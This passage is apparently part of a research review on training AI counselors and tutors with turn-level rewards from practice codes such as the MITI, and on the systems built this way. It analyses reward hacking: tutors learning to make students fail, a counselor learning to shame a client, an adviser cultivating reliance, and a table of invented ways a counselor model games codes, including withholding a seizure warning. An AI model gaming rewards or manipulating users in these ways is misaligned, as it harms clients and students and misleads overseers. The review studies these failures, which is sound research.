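The obvious fix is a conditional rule, such as giving the point for prompting at first and for explaining after the student has failed twice. Training stays myopic even though the judge reads the earlier conversation, because that conversation took place before the tutor wrote its reply.

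With such a rule, myopic training matters a great deal. Suppose explaining to a stuck student earns 2 points and prompting earns 1, and the student could solve each problem after one good prompt. Over three turns, three good prompts earn 3 points. Two useless prompts followed by an explanation earn 4, because the useless prompts still count as prompts and leave the student stuck. A tutor trained on the total therefore has an incentive to make the student fail, while one trained on each turn's reward alone does not, although it will still explain when a failure happens.

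A condition like this can still fail for other reasons. Students may learn that typing "idk" twice gets them the answer, and two failed attempts may mean that a student is confused, careless or just tired.

### Why adding up the scores is not myopic

Developers who score single turns often add the scores together for training. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) combines the rewards for each turn into one weighted sum for the conversation. *UserRL* (2025), a framework for training assistants on conversations with users, has an option that credits each turn with the discounted rewards of the turns after it. Neither method is myopic, because later rewards can reinforce earlier turns. Readers who know only that a reward is turn-level therefore know where the score comes from, but can't tell which turns it reinforces.

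Ray's counselor could earn more reward by making him ashamed. Suppose a complex reflection earns 2 points and a question earns 0, as in the first set of weights in the last section. If the counselor keeps the conversation calm, Ray gives short, practical answers, and the counselor has to ask a question before there is more to reflect. If the counselor instead opens with "What do your kids think when they find you asleep on the couch?", Ray is ashamed, talks at length, and gives the counselor something to reflect in every turn.

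| Turn | Calm conversation | Points | Painful opening | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complex Reflection | 2 | Question | 0 |
| 2 | Question | 0 | Complex Reflection | 2 |
| 3 | Complex Reflection | 2 | Complex Reflection | 2 |
| 4 | Question | 0 | Complex Reflection | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | | 6 |

A counselor trained on the total reward learns to upset Ray. With discounting, the painful opening earns more whenever γ is above about 0.68. Under myopic training, the counselor reflects, because reflecting earns 2 points on the first turn and the painful opening earns 0.

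A penalty does not reliably fix this. If the judge heard blame in the question and coded it as Confront, which scores −3, the painful opening would score lower than the alternative over four turns. Over six turns it would score higher, 7 points to 6, because the counselor would have more time to make up for the penalty.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, does the same kind of calculation for an adviser that can make a person more reliant on it. In each round, the adviser can give its best answer or a slightly worse one that builds reliance. The worse answer lowers approval by 0.1 in that round. It also raises reliance by 0.01 if the person starts with none, and each unit of reliance adds 1 to approval in every later round, because people who already defer to the adviser question it less.

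In a 15-round session with a discount factor γ of 0.95, the gain over the 14 later rounds totals 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, which is less than the loss from cultivating reliance. A 16th round raises the total to about 0.102, which exceeds the loss, so the best policy is to cultivate reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. Oberman shows that for these values cultivating reliance is not worthwhile at any session length when γ is below about 0.91, and myopic training is well below that threshold. Keeping sessions short and wiping the adviser's memory between them also removes the incentive, but it gives up continuity that benefits people.

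Adding up the points also creates an incentive to keep the conversation going. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at each step can favor longer sequences or a delayed ending. If Ray's counselor earns an average of one point per turn, it earns fewer total points when a client decides to cut down and says goodbye than when the client keeps talking.

Theorists have known about this for a long time. In one well-known case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal earned extra points along the way and learned to ride in loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to extra rewards that lack a particular form:

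extra reward = γ·Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ can be any score for how promising a situation is. If Φ is 1 when Ray is calm and 0 when he is upset, and γ is 1, upsetting him loses a point and calming him down earns it back, for no net gain. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, such rewards add the same constant to the return of every policy from a given starting point, so they give no advantage to a policy that repeats such a cycle.

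Code points do not have this form, since a reflection earns 2 points whatever situation it leaves Ray in. Rewriting them in this form wouldn't help much, because rewards that add the same amount to every policy's total reward can speed up learning toward a goal but can't define one, and in this proposal the code is meant to define the goal.

Developers can also accidentally select for the total score across a conversation if they train ten versions of a counselor myopically and release the one with the highest average score per conversation. This favors whatever raises the total, including provocation. The effect is far weaker than that of training on the total, but developers could avoid it by scoring each version's single replies to the same fixed set of conversation openings.

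### When the client's reply enters the reward

The safety argument depends on the judge scoring the turn before the client replies. A reward for change talk in the reply has to be scored afterward, and the last section showed how easily a model could exploit such a reward.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan environment. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. Because the frozen copy never changed, the model in training could no longer coordinate with its future self. It still learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy reacted to the tone without intending to cheat. Myopic optimization did not prevent this, because the approval now depended on how the summary affected the frozen copy's decision.

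A simulated client could serve the same role as the frozen copy. If it tends to promise to drink less whenever the counselor sounds disappointed, a counselor model rewarded for change talk would learn to sound disappointed, even if neither the developer nor the simulated client knew why this worked. If trained with real clients, the model would learn to use whatever tone gets them to make promises.

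With a one-turn reward, the model can't increase its reward by cultivating reliance over weeks. It can still do so within one exchange through guilt, flattery and leading questions, which are most of what a counselor should avoid.

Clients' replies still hold information that the codes miss. Developers can use it by reading the replies when they revise the coding scheme, while keeping the replies out of the reward. For example, a developer might find that clients tend to resist reflections that end on what they won't do, and ask MI experts whether the scheme should score those reflections lower. The experts can tell whether the resistance shows a counseling error or only an uncomfortable truth.

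### What has to be true

A one-turn code can substitute for long-term judgment only if its theory is right, meaning that the moves it rewards are the ones that help people later. Outcome studies support this only weakly. If the theory is wrong, the model learns the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge, and applies those mistakes more consistently than a human practitioner would.

The code also has to capture enough of the context. The stuck student is the simplest case where it fails, and a better rule might fix that. Other features are harder to write down, such as whether Ray is silent because of reluctance or thought.

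Turn-level reward also requires that good conversations break down into turns that each look good on their own. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) gives an example in which a harmful-content filter rates two candidate replies as equally harmless. Simulating the rest of the conversation shows that one of them, which is about vapes, is more likely to lead to drugs. A check on single replies would miss this difference unless its designer had anticipated the connection.

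Teaching also has the opposite problem, in which a turn that looks poor is part of a good sequence. A tutor might let Maya finish a wrong solution without comment, then ask her to put her answer back into the equation. The tutor gets no reward for the silence under a code that rewards prompting, so it learns to interrupt at the first mistake, and Maya never finds the contradiction herself. In the training video with the Rounder, the counselor's early replies seemed to encourage sustain talk, but the counselor may have been doing something similar.

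Counting the next turn's reward as well may not fix this, because looking slightly further ahead does not always help. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a tempting path and ends up with −91. Where a tutor's strategy takes two or three turns, a better fix would be to score those turns together as a single step, as the TutorMoments researchers did in their benchmark. However, the client's replies within the block then come before the score, so the model can again gain by influencing them.

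### What the model cannot discover

Farquhar and colleagues prove that myopic training would find the best policy if the approval for each action equaled the true value of the best possible continuation. No code comes close to this standard. Their result for a good but imperfect expert is more useful. If the approval for each action is the true expected result when the expert takes over afterwards, the trained model does at least as well as the expert. It improves on the expert by choosing the best action at each step, while an imitator would copy the expert's mistakes.

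Something similar may happen with codes, although a code is a much cruder guide than a true expected result. The human tutors in the TutorMoments transcripts seldom responded appropriately to moments that called for rigor. A model that did so every time would teach differently from nearly all of them while using only moves that their teachers would recognize, and that consistency could be very valuable.

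The model can't find a move that isn't in the code. Suppose a tutor asks Maya to write a solution with a deliberate mistake for the tutor to find, and this would teach her more than any prompt. The judge has no code for this move, so it earns 0 while an ordinary prompt earns 1, and training makes the move rarer. Farquhar and colleagues compare such missed moves to AlphaGo's "Move 37" in a 2016 match, which an overseer could not have approved of in advance because it looked like a blunder to expert Go players, though it turned out to be brilliant.

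The comparison with Go probably overstates the loss for counseling. In Go the reward is winning, so a strange move that wins is a good move. A client's later ratings may only reflect dependence on the counselor, so a method that earns high ratings for reasons no counselor can explain could be good or bad. Giving up such methods seems reasonable while nobody can tell which. Tutoring would lose more by giving them up, because a good score on a test a month later is much harder to get through manipulation than a good rating, and researchers could trust the test to reveal a good new move.

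New practice would then have to come from outside the training loop. Researchers could let a tutor try unusual moves in a trial, measure what students remember weeks later, work out why a successful move helps, and add the move to the coding scheme. This is slower than letting the model learn directly from results, but researchers already revise their coding schemes from time to time.

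## What happened when models were trained on practice codes

Researchers have trained several AI counselors and tutors with scores that reflect some of practitioners' judgment. None of the systems described here tests the pure form of the proposal, which scores each reply with an established code and ignores what happens later. The counseling systems come closer than the tutoring systems, whose developers rewarded the whole conversation.

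### Counselors rewarded for one turn

*MIThinker* comes closest to one-turn training on motivational interviewing (MI) codes. Before each counselor turn, a small language model writes a private note on what the client seems to believe, want, intend and feel, and how much they trust the counselor. The note then names one of eight strategies, such as an open question, a complex reflection or advice. A larger general-purpose model reads the note and writes the reply. The researchers trained only the small model.

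The data came from 110 good sessions in AnnoMI, a public collection of staged motivational interviewing (MI) demonstrations in which experts have labeled the counselor's moves. Nobody recorded what the counselors were thinking, so a stronger language model made up notes of thoughts that could have led to each reply. The researchers kept a note only if it helped GPT-4o write a reply closer to the counselor's. The small model first learned to imitate these notes, about 31,000 in all, and was then trained with reinforcement learning.

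The reward for a note is at most three points. One point is for correct format, and up to one is for the reasoning, as rated by a general reward model. The remaining score, also worth up to one point, compares six labels in the note with those in the invented one. Five of the labels describe the client's state of mind and one gives the strategy, so the strategy label is worth a sixth of a point, or about 6% of the maximum.

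This training is myopic because the conversation up to each turn comes from a recording, no client responds to the model, and each note earns only its own reward. But the strategy label gives the model credit for choosing what the counselor chose at that moment, so a reflection counts where the counselor reflected and a question counts where the counselor asked one. The reward therefore takes the counselor's timing into account, which a fixed number of points per code would not. A different strategy that would have worked as well gets no credit. On test sessions, the finished system chose the counselor's strategy 43% of the time.

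To evaluate whole sessions, the researchers had GPT-4o play the clients. A classifier with a little over 70% accuracy coded the counselor's replies, and GPT-4o gave the four MITI global scores. The table shows the version in which GPT-4o also wrote the counselor's replies.

| Measure | GPT-4o with a plain MI prompt | With notes, imitation only | With notes, after reinforcement learning | Human counselors in good sessions |
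|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.28 |
| Complex share of reflections | 19% | 74% | 63% | 51% |
| MI-consistent replies | 84% | 93% | 95% | 82% |
| Cultivating Change Talk | 2.51 | 3.09 | 3.14 | 3.95 |
| Softening Sustain Talk | 2.69 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.88 |
| Partnership | 2.55 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 4.07 |
| Empathy | 2.94 | 3.08 | 3.11 | 4.19 |

Nearly all the improvement came before reinforcement learning, which added 0.06 to the reflection-to-question ratio and at most 0.08 to any global score. The system's reported global scores are 0.8 to 1.1 points below those of human counselors on a five-point scale, though the researchers call them comparable. Its average for Partnership and Empathy is 3.14, below the 3.5 the MITI manual suggests for fair practice, although its reflection counts reach the manual's thresholds. CASAA's role-plays showed the same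 split between counts and global scores.

The trained notes did raise the share of simulated clients who ended the session motivated to change, from 32% of 190 with the plain prompt to 47%. An earlier system by some of the same researchers, which runs several prompts before each reply, reached 53% but took about 33 seconds per turn instead of five.

Zhang and colleagues went further with single replies. Their data set of paired replies, PsychoCounsel-Preference, described earlier, contains about 36,000 pairs, including the test set. Three of the seven principles that GPT-4o used to rate the replies are close to MI: encouraging self-exploration, supporting autonomy and matching the client's readiness to change. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply in a pair had the higher rating. Then Llama 3 8B, a small open model, wrote eight replies to each client message. The reward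 model scored them, and training made the highest-scoring reply more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The researchers repeated this process with the updated model.

Before training, the small model beat GPT-4o in 29% of comparisons. It won 73% after training on the original pairs and 87% after the repeated rounds. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was both the opponent and the judge, and it judged by the principles used in training. Some of the advantage came from length, since the win rate fell to 77% when the researchers asked for replies as long as GPT-4o's.

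Two therapists then compared 200 pairs of replies in no fixed order, and their choices matched GPT-4o's 82.5% of the time. They preferred the trained model's replies on nearly every principle. When replies had no length limit, they chose the trained model's reply for self-exploration every time, but chose GPT-4o's reply for clarity 80% of the time.

Each of these judgments covers one reply to one message. An example that the researchers present as a success shows what such judgments can miss. The message comes from someone who had begun to fear that people were poisoning them and that relatives would kill them. The trained model's reply is warm, asks about other symptoms, and offers to look for triggers and teach grounding techniques. Neither this reply nor GPT-4o's suggests a psychiatric assessment. The seven principles, as the researchers summarize them, include avoiding harmful language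 but not noticing when a person needs a doctor. The researchers say that a therapist should review the model's replies before clients see them.

*Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (Zhang and Ive, 2025) also uses a reward that covers one reply, but the reward includes no practice code. It adds up five automatic scores, for fluency, a suitable emotion label, similarity to the client's message, empathetic language and positive sentiment. The model was GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, trained on scripts of the television drama *In Treatment*. A judge model rated its replies 1.06 out of 5 before training, 1.66 after imitation and 1.72 after reinforcement learning, so here too most of the gain came from imitation. The final model matched the therapist's emotion label 99% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because most of the therapists' lines are labeled "neutral".

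### A facilitator rewarded over a session

Group counseling is harder to simulate because the participants also respond to each other. Abulimiti, Maraev and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Facilitator for Simulated Group Motivational Interviewing*, trained a facilitator for sessions with two simulated participants. A small network picks the type of the facilitator's next move, and a language model puts that move into words. Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune (2025), from the same laboratory, divided the work similarly in *Tailored Conversations beyond LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning to move a one-to-one motivational interview through its phases and adapt it to different kinds of client.

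The poster on the group facilitator describes its reward only as an evaluation of outcomes. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, normally credits a move for later rewards, so the training was probably not myopic. The table gives average counts with four language models, first without and then with the trained facilitator.

| Average count | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
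|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's reflections | 0.12 → 3.47 | 0.05 → 0.67 | 4.07 → 5.12 | 3.30 → 4.23 |
| Facilitator's questions | 3.82 → 4.87 | 0.65 → 5.05 | 5.38 → 2.75 | 4.90 → 5.68 |
| Participants' change talk | 0.83 → 0.63 | 10.38 → 16.23 | 4.37 → 4.90 | 3.93 → 5.90 |
| Participants' sustain talk | 1.83 → 2.25 | 0.80 → 1.13 | 1.87 → 2.02 | 6.67 → 6.23 |

The facilitator's behavior changed more reliably than the participants' did. Reflections rose significantly with all four models. Abulimiti and colleagues also regard fewer questions as good practice, but questions fell only with Mistral Nemo, the only model with which the facilitator reached the MITI's fair ratio of one reflection per question. Participants' change talk rose significantly with two models, and their sustain talk did not change significantly with any.

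The choice of language model affected the amount of change talk more than training did. Before training, participants averaged 0.8 change-talk statements in the Llama sessions and 10.4 in the Mistral 7B sessions, a larger difference than training produced with any of the four models.

### Tutors rewarded for the whole conversation

Tutoring researchers have mostly argued that one reply is too small a unit, because withholding an answer pays off only several turns later. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, a 7-billion-parameter tutor held eight conversations about each math problem with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B. After each conversation, the student tried the problem again several times. Judge models checked whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had been helpful. The reward was

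reward = share of the student's attempts that are correct − λ if any judge rejects the conversation

and every tutor turn got the same credit. The penalty λ sets how much good teaching counts against right answers. The table shows results on 500 new problems. The pedagogy score comes from a separate reward model that played no part in training, and higher is better.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate | Conversations that gave away the solution | Pedagogy score |
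|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11 points | 29% | −0.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36 points | 90% | −2.8 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25 points | 11% | 3.9 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21 points | 5% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33 points | 35% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4 points | 1% | 6.8 |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer. The student retried the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so telling was the easiest way to raise the score. The penalty reduced telling, but the student also solved fewer problems, and a developer has to decide how large a drop to accept.

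*PEARL* replaces the student's test with expert-style judgment of the conversation. A judge model, trained on about 800,000 annotations by Gemini 3 Pro, scores each full dialogue on eight dimensions, including accuracy, not giving the answer away, Socratic guidance, adapting to the student and emotional support. On 300 pairs of dialogues, it agreed with experienced teachers 82% of the time, and 69% of the time when the two dialogues were close in quality. The students were simulated, each with traits such as perseverance and attention and an explicit record of which ideas it had mastered.

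A different judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the 30-billion-parameter tutor an average of 69 out of 100 before training and 84 afterwards. The tutor's score for not leaking answers rose from 41 to 77, and its score for prompting students to reflect rose from 37 to 83. When teachers compared the trained and untrained tutors without knowing which was which, they preferred the trained one in 64% of comparisons and the untrained one in 31%. But they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, two general models now about a year old, to the trained tutor.

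Macina and colleagues kept the student's test but changed it so that telling would not help. Their tutor, EDUARDO, works through one problem with a frozen copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The student then tries a new problem with the same structure and different numbers or a different story. The researchers hide everything the tutor wrote, so the student has only its own side of the conversation to work from. When the student improves, the gain is

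gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) ÷ (1 − solve rate before)

A student who solved 40% of attempts before and 70% afterwards has a gain of 0.5, or half the possible improvement. The two gates described earlier then apply, and long-winded tutors lose some of their gain.

The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, raised the gain on new problems from 0.22 to 0.29. This gain is a poor measure of tutor quality because much of it comes from the student's own attempts. Two older tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still got gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Macina and colleagues therefore base their claims on outside benchmarks. On one set of dialogues between real teachers and simulated students, a separate reward model scored EDUARDO's reply above the teacher's in 89% of cases, up from 82% before training. On another set, EDUARDO's win rate fell from 84%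 to 82%.

### Which moves a tutor learned from test results

EDUARDO is useful evidence about practice codes because its reward did not specify any move to use. Macina and colleagues classified its replies before and after training, using the 13 moves in TutorMoments.

| Move | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding or funneling questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Prompting for explanation or justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
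| Explaining, modeling or co-solving | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers, steps or corrections | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirmations and check-ins | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gate against handing over solutions would be expected to reduce explaining and answer-giving. The rise in asking for justification is more interesting, since the tutor could have satisfied the gate with hints or analogies instead. Macina and colleagues think the tutor came to favor this move because the student could use only its own words in the test, so the tutor gained by getting the student to write out its reasoning. This gives some independent support to the teachers who value that move, although the student was simulated.

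The result agrees less well with other schemes. The largest increase was in guiding or funneling questions, which PIVOT classifies as answer-revealing. Perhaps a tutor benefits from leading a simulated student step by step, or perhaps PIVOT is too strict about leading questions.

Withdrawing support, in which the tutor steps back and lets the student work alone, fell to zero. Teachers use it because it helps students over many problems, but every EDUARDO conversation ended after one problem and a test. An expert code could do better than a measured outcome here, because it can reward stepping back based on the effects teachers have seen over a term, even if the training conversation is too short to show them.

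### Training compared with instructions

Developers can also put experts' knowledge into the prompt without changing the model, as PIVOT does. Macina and colleagues ran each tutor on 100 TutorMoments situations, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that explained the benchmark's criteria, which allows a rough comparison. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Tutor | Prompt | Scaffolding | Rigor | Avoiding over-help |
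|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, EDUARDO's starting point | Plain | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | With criteria | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO-27B | Plain | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| EDUARDO-27B | With criteria | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Plain | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | With criteria | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

For the same starting model, explaining the criteria raised rigor to 0.60, while training raised it only to 0.44. Training did better on scaffolding, and the two together did better than either alone. A larger commercial model with good instructions beat them all on rigor. The comparison favors prompting somewhat, since the prompt described exactly what the judge would look for. (The benchmark's own developers found no model above 22% on rigor moments with a plain prompt, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.)

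Instructing a model also gives it less opportunity than training does to find replies that satisfy only the wording of a code, because it isn't optimized against the score thousands of times. If teachers change their minds about a move, the developer only has to edit a paragraph of the instructions. Training is attractive mainly when the model must be small and fast, or when it has to teach well without a long prompt. EDUARDO used about 155 tokens of private reasoning per turn with the plain prompt, compared with roughly 370 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 970 for the model EDUARDO was trained from.

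### The systems by horizon

The next table sorts the systems by how much of the conversation each reward covers. It includes the health coach of Long and colleagues, who used rewritten MITI scales.

| System | What the score rewards | Source of the score | Horizon | Other person during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MIThinker* | The counselor's strategy and view of the client, format, sound reasoning | Comparison with invented notes; a reward model | One note per turn | None, recorded sessions |
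| Zhang and colleagues | Seven counseling principles | GPT-4o, then a reward model | One reply | None, written messages |
| Zhang and Ive | Five qualities of the text | Automatic scores and classifiers | One reply | None, television scripts |
| Long and colleagues | Three rewritten MITI scales | Judge model | One turn, plus discounted later turns | Simulated client |
| Abulimiti and colleagues | Outcomes | Automatic reward module | Probably discounted over the session | Two simulated participants |
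| *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* | Correct answers, with a penalty for poor teaching | Simulated student and judge models | Whole conversation | Simulated student |
| *PEARL* | Eight dimensions of tutoring | Trained judge model | Whole conversation | Simulated student |
| Macina and colleagues | Gain on a new problem, with two gates | Simulated student and judge model | Whole conversation | Simulated student |

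None of these eight systems trains a model myopically on an established fidelity code. The counselor models with the shortest horizons use custom scores or make the code a small part of a larger reward. Long and colleagues use something close to the MITI, but their reward also counts later turns.

The one-turn counselors also trained only by replying to existing messages, so they never faced a situation that their own earlier replies had created. A counselor that asks too many intrusive questions has to deal with a withdrawn client on the next turn, and recordings of competent sessions contain few such clients. Myopic training can still include these situations if a developer lets the model talk to a simulated client for ten turns, scores each turn separately, and lets each score reinforce only its own turn.

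The results also don't show which horizon works better, because the systems differ in task, starting model and judge. A fair test would train one model twice on the same code, once rewarding each turn only for its own score and once adding up the scores across turns. If the warnings about adding scores are right, the second version would earn more points over a conversation, but independent counselors would like its individual replies less.

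### What simulated people and judge models can show

Simulated people are good enough to show that a reward changes a model's behavior and to catch a reward that plainly fails, as when a tutor trained without a penalty gave away 90% of solutions. They can also show that a change isn't limited to one simulator. PEARL's average score rose by 11 to 15 points with each of three simulated students, two of which it had not trained with.

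The simulated students in *PEARL* resembled real ones more closely in single replies than over whole dialogues. When experts compared a real student's reply with a simulated one, they identified the source 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Over whole dialogues, about two thirds of the simulated students' turns contained a correct attempt and under 5% an incorrect one. They showed frustration or lost interest in 3% of turns, and students from the two older simulators never did. A tutor that frustrates or bores students would therefore lose very little reward with any of these simulators.

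Simulated clients raise a further difficulty, because their designers have to decide what makes them open up. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, the client follows fixed rules. It normally refuses a turn that asks for more than two things at once, and in the first two stages it refuses questions about next steps or commitment. Any MI trainer would recognize these rules as sensible, but doing well with this client shows that a counselor follows the designers' theory of counseling and adds no evidence about whether the theory is true. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) makes the general point that a counselor's success with hypothetical clients would not accurately reflect its success with real ones.

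EDUARDO's student avoids some of this because it has no instructions on how to behave and its mistakes aren't scripted. But it is still a frozen model, and Macina and colleagues note that it lacks working memory, feelings and the misconceptions that children develop. It also cannot forget a method over time, so no version of this experiment can measure whether learning lasts.

Small differences in a judge model's instructions and definitions can change the result greatly. Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model for the 2025 tutor, gave away solutions in 29% of conversations according to that study's judge. The figure was 93% in Macina and colleagues' setup, which also counts leaving the student only trivial work. In that setup, the trained 2025 tutor gave away solutions in 83% of conversations, and its student gained no more than the untrained model's did.

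The judge used to train a model is the least trustworthy source for evaluating it. PEARL's training judge scored the trained tutor at 92.9 and GPT-5.1 at 91.8. An outside judge scored them at 84.2 and 85.7, and teachers preferred GPT-5.1 by 52% to 38%. The differences between the scores are small, and all three evaluations showed that PEARL improved on its starting model. But only the training judge ranked PEARL above GPT-5.1, which is the result a developer would most like to advertise.

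The human evaluators were teachers, therapists and counseling experts who read transcripts. No tests with real students or clients were reported for any of the tutoring or counseling models in the table. The trials with real students described earlier, such as Bastani and colleagues' trial of a guarded GPT-4 tutor, tested instructions given to a model rather than training. Some reluctance to test counseling models with clients is understandable, since the developers of both MIThinker and PsychoCounsel-Preference present their models as aids for research or for supervised therapists. The lack of tests with students is harder to justify, because Tutor CoPilot's exit tickets show that a school can measure short-term learning within an ordinary lesson. A developer could randomly assign students to versions of the same tutor from before and after training.

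## How a model could raise its score without practicing better

A human trainee who knows that compliments earn a code can also scatter them through a session to raise their score. The MITI includes several rules to keep this from working, but a developer who turns it into a reward for single turns can drop most of those rules without noticing.

### The manual's rules against inflated scores

Coders credit an affirmation only if it names a strength, effort or good intention of the specific client, so "You did great!" and "I am really proud of you" don't count. Credit for repeated affirmations usually ends after the first two or three. Moyers and colleagues call this the "three strikes" rule.

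A reflection that only sets up a question earns no credit either. If the counselor says "You mentioned that mornings are hard. What happens then?", the coder assigns only a Question, because the first sentence just introduces it. If the counselor paused after that sentence for the client to respond, the coder would assign it a Simple Reflection. A routine "What do you think of that?" may not count as Seeking Collaboration, and a coder who can't decide should withhold the code. Emphasizing Autonomy needs the clearest evidence, and a borderline case gets either no code or one that requires less evidence.

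Perfunctory requests for permission lower the Partnership score. Moyers and colleagues also suggest lowering it when the counselor asks permission for nearly every comment, gives the client no time to answer, or takes a general yes as permission to unload information for several minutes.

Most of these rules rely on the coder's sense of what is genuine, which comes partly from the speaker's voice. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (2026) describes human coders using intonation, pauses and emphasis, and gives the example of a client who says "I suppose I could try" in a flat, hesitant tone. A model scoring a typed reply can only judge whether the words fit this client at this moment, so it needs the conversation.

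A judge that sees only the latest reply can still deny credit for vague praise or a set-up statement. But it can't tell whether the praise is the fourth of its kind, whether the client agreed to hear advice, or whether the counselor has asked permission before every remark. Giving the judge the earlier conversation lets it check most of these things. However, a model trained to maximize only the reward for its current reply has no reason to save affirmations for when the client needs one, so it would tend to use its three credited affirmations in the opening minutes.

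### Six ways to game the code

The next table gives an invented example of each way a counselor model could earn codes without helping. The client, Ray, drinks four beers most nights.

| Way of gaming | Situation | Counselor's reply | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula reflection | Ray says the beers help him switch off | "It sounds like part of you wants to change and part of you doesn't." | Complex Reflection |
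| Stock autonomy phrase around persuasion | Ray has not asked for advice | "The choice is yours, but in my opinion you should stop drinking tonight." | Emphasizing Autonomy, Persuade with Permission |
| Padding | Ray says he is foggy at work | "You want your mornings back. It took honesty to say that. Would it be all right to talk about weeknights? You're in charge here." | Complex Reflection, Affirm, Seeking Collaboration, Emphasizing Autonomy |
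| Avoiding a hard topic | Ray mentions that he drove his kids home after six beers | "Being a good father matters a lot to you." | Affirm |
| Withholding a needed answer | A woman who drinks a bottle of vodka a day asks if she can safely stop tomorrow | "You want to do this safely. What have you heard about stopping?" | Simple Reflection, Question |
| Putting words in the client's mouth | Ray says his wife wants him to cut down | "You've started to think she's right." | Complex Reflection |

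(The list leaves out provoking distress to earn later reflections, because myopic training removes that incentive.)

Adding a stock phrase is probably the easiest of these methods. Moyers and colleagues give the same two codes to a very similar sentence about staying in treatment. Without "The choice is yours, but", the advice to Ray would be a plain Persuade. With the first set of weights used earlier and a 2-point penalty for Persuade, those five words raise the score from −2 to 2. They may also do some good, since Ray hears that he can refuse. But a model that puts them before every instruction has only learned a phrase that earns points, and Ray will soon stop paying attention to it.

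A model can protect its score by avoiding the drunk driving, since warning Ray about it could count as Confront. The MITI does leave a legitimate way to raise it, because a counselor who mentions a concern and asks whether to share it earns Seeking Collaboration. But sharing the concern then earns nothing, so a model has a reason to ask and little reason to follow through. Chen and colleagues found a version of this avoidance in trained models. Counselor models optimized on preferences between replies could become more attuned to the client while doing less to keep the conversation on the change.

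The woman with the vodka needs to hear that stopping suddenly after drinking that much can cause seizures, and that she should see a doctor first. That would be coded as Giving Information, which doesn't count toward any MITI summary score. Asking what she already knows is good MI technique if the model then gives her the information on the next turn. But a myopic reward gives the model a point or two for asking and nothing for telling her, on this turn and every later one, so the model can keep earning points by asking and never warn her.

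Putting words in Ray's mouth is the hardest to detect, because a good complex reflection also states something the client has not said. On the MITI's Empathy scale, counselors score 5 for grasping what a client means but has not yet said, and 2 if their reflections often misread the client. Only Ray knows whether the counselor has understood or misread him. His next reply might show which, but if the reward depends on that reply, the model can gain by influencing what he says. He may also agree out of politeness, and his "I suppose so" would then look like change talk that the counselor had drawn out.

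### What the code never checks

Coders separate Giving Information from Persuade by how neutral the counselor sounds and whether the information carries a message to change. They don't have to judge whether it is true. If the counselor neutrally told the woman that most heavy drinkers can stop overnight without risk, the correct code would still be Giving Information. Bad advice given with permission also gets the same code as good advice. Macina and colleagues added a separate gate for incorrect statements to their tutor's reward, and a counseling model's reward would need one at least as much.

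The code also takes the change goal as given. A model that pursues the wrong goal, such as weight loss for a client with an eating disorder, can score very well by skillfully drawing out the client's reasons for eating less. None of the ten codes or four global scores specifically covers planning, which turns a client's decision into specific actions. The developer has to check facts, goals and plans separately, because a model can get all of them wrong without losing points.

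### Scores that models already reach

Language models can earn high MITI counts without being trained on the code. Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling*, took 12 good sessions about alcohol from the AnnoMI collection and had GPT-4 write a new counselor line at every turn, given the real conversation up to that point. Two researchers then coded the human and GPT-4 versions. Jha and colleagues compared ten newer models with a human expert.

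Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level motivational interviewing for health behavior improvement with LLMs*, trained three small Chinese-language models to imitate 2,000 counseling conversations that GPT-4 had rewritten in MI style. The researchers played clients with problems such as insomnia or too much phone use in 30 sessions, which two graduate students coded blind alongside 30 sessions from AnnoMI. In the table, the adherent share is the number of MI-adherent codes divided by the total of adherent and non-adherent codes.

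| Who was counseling | Reflections per question | Complex share of reflections | Adherent share |
|---|---|---|---|
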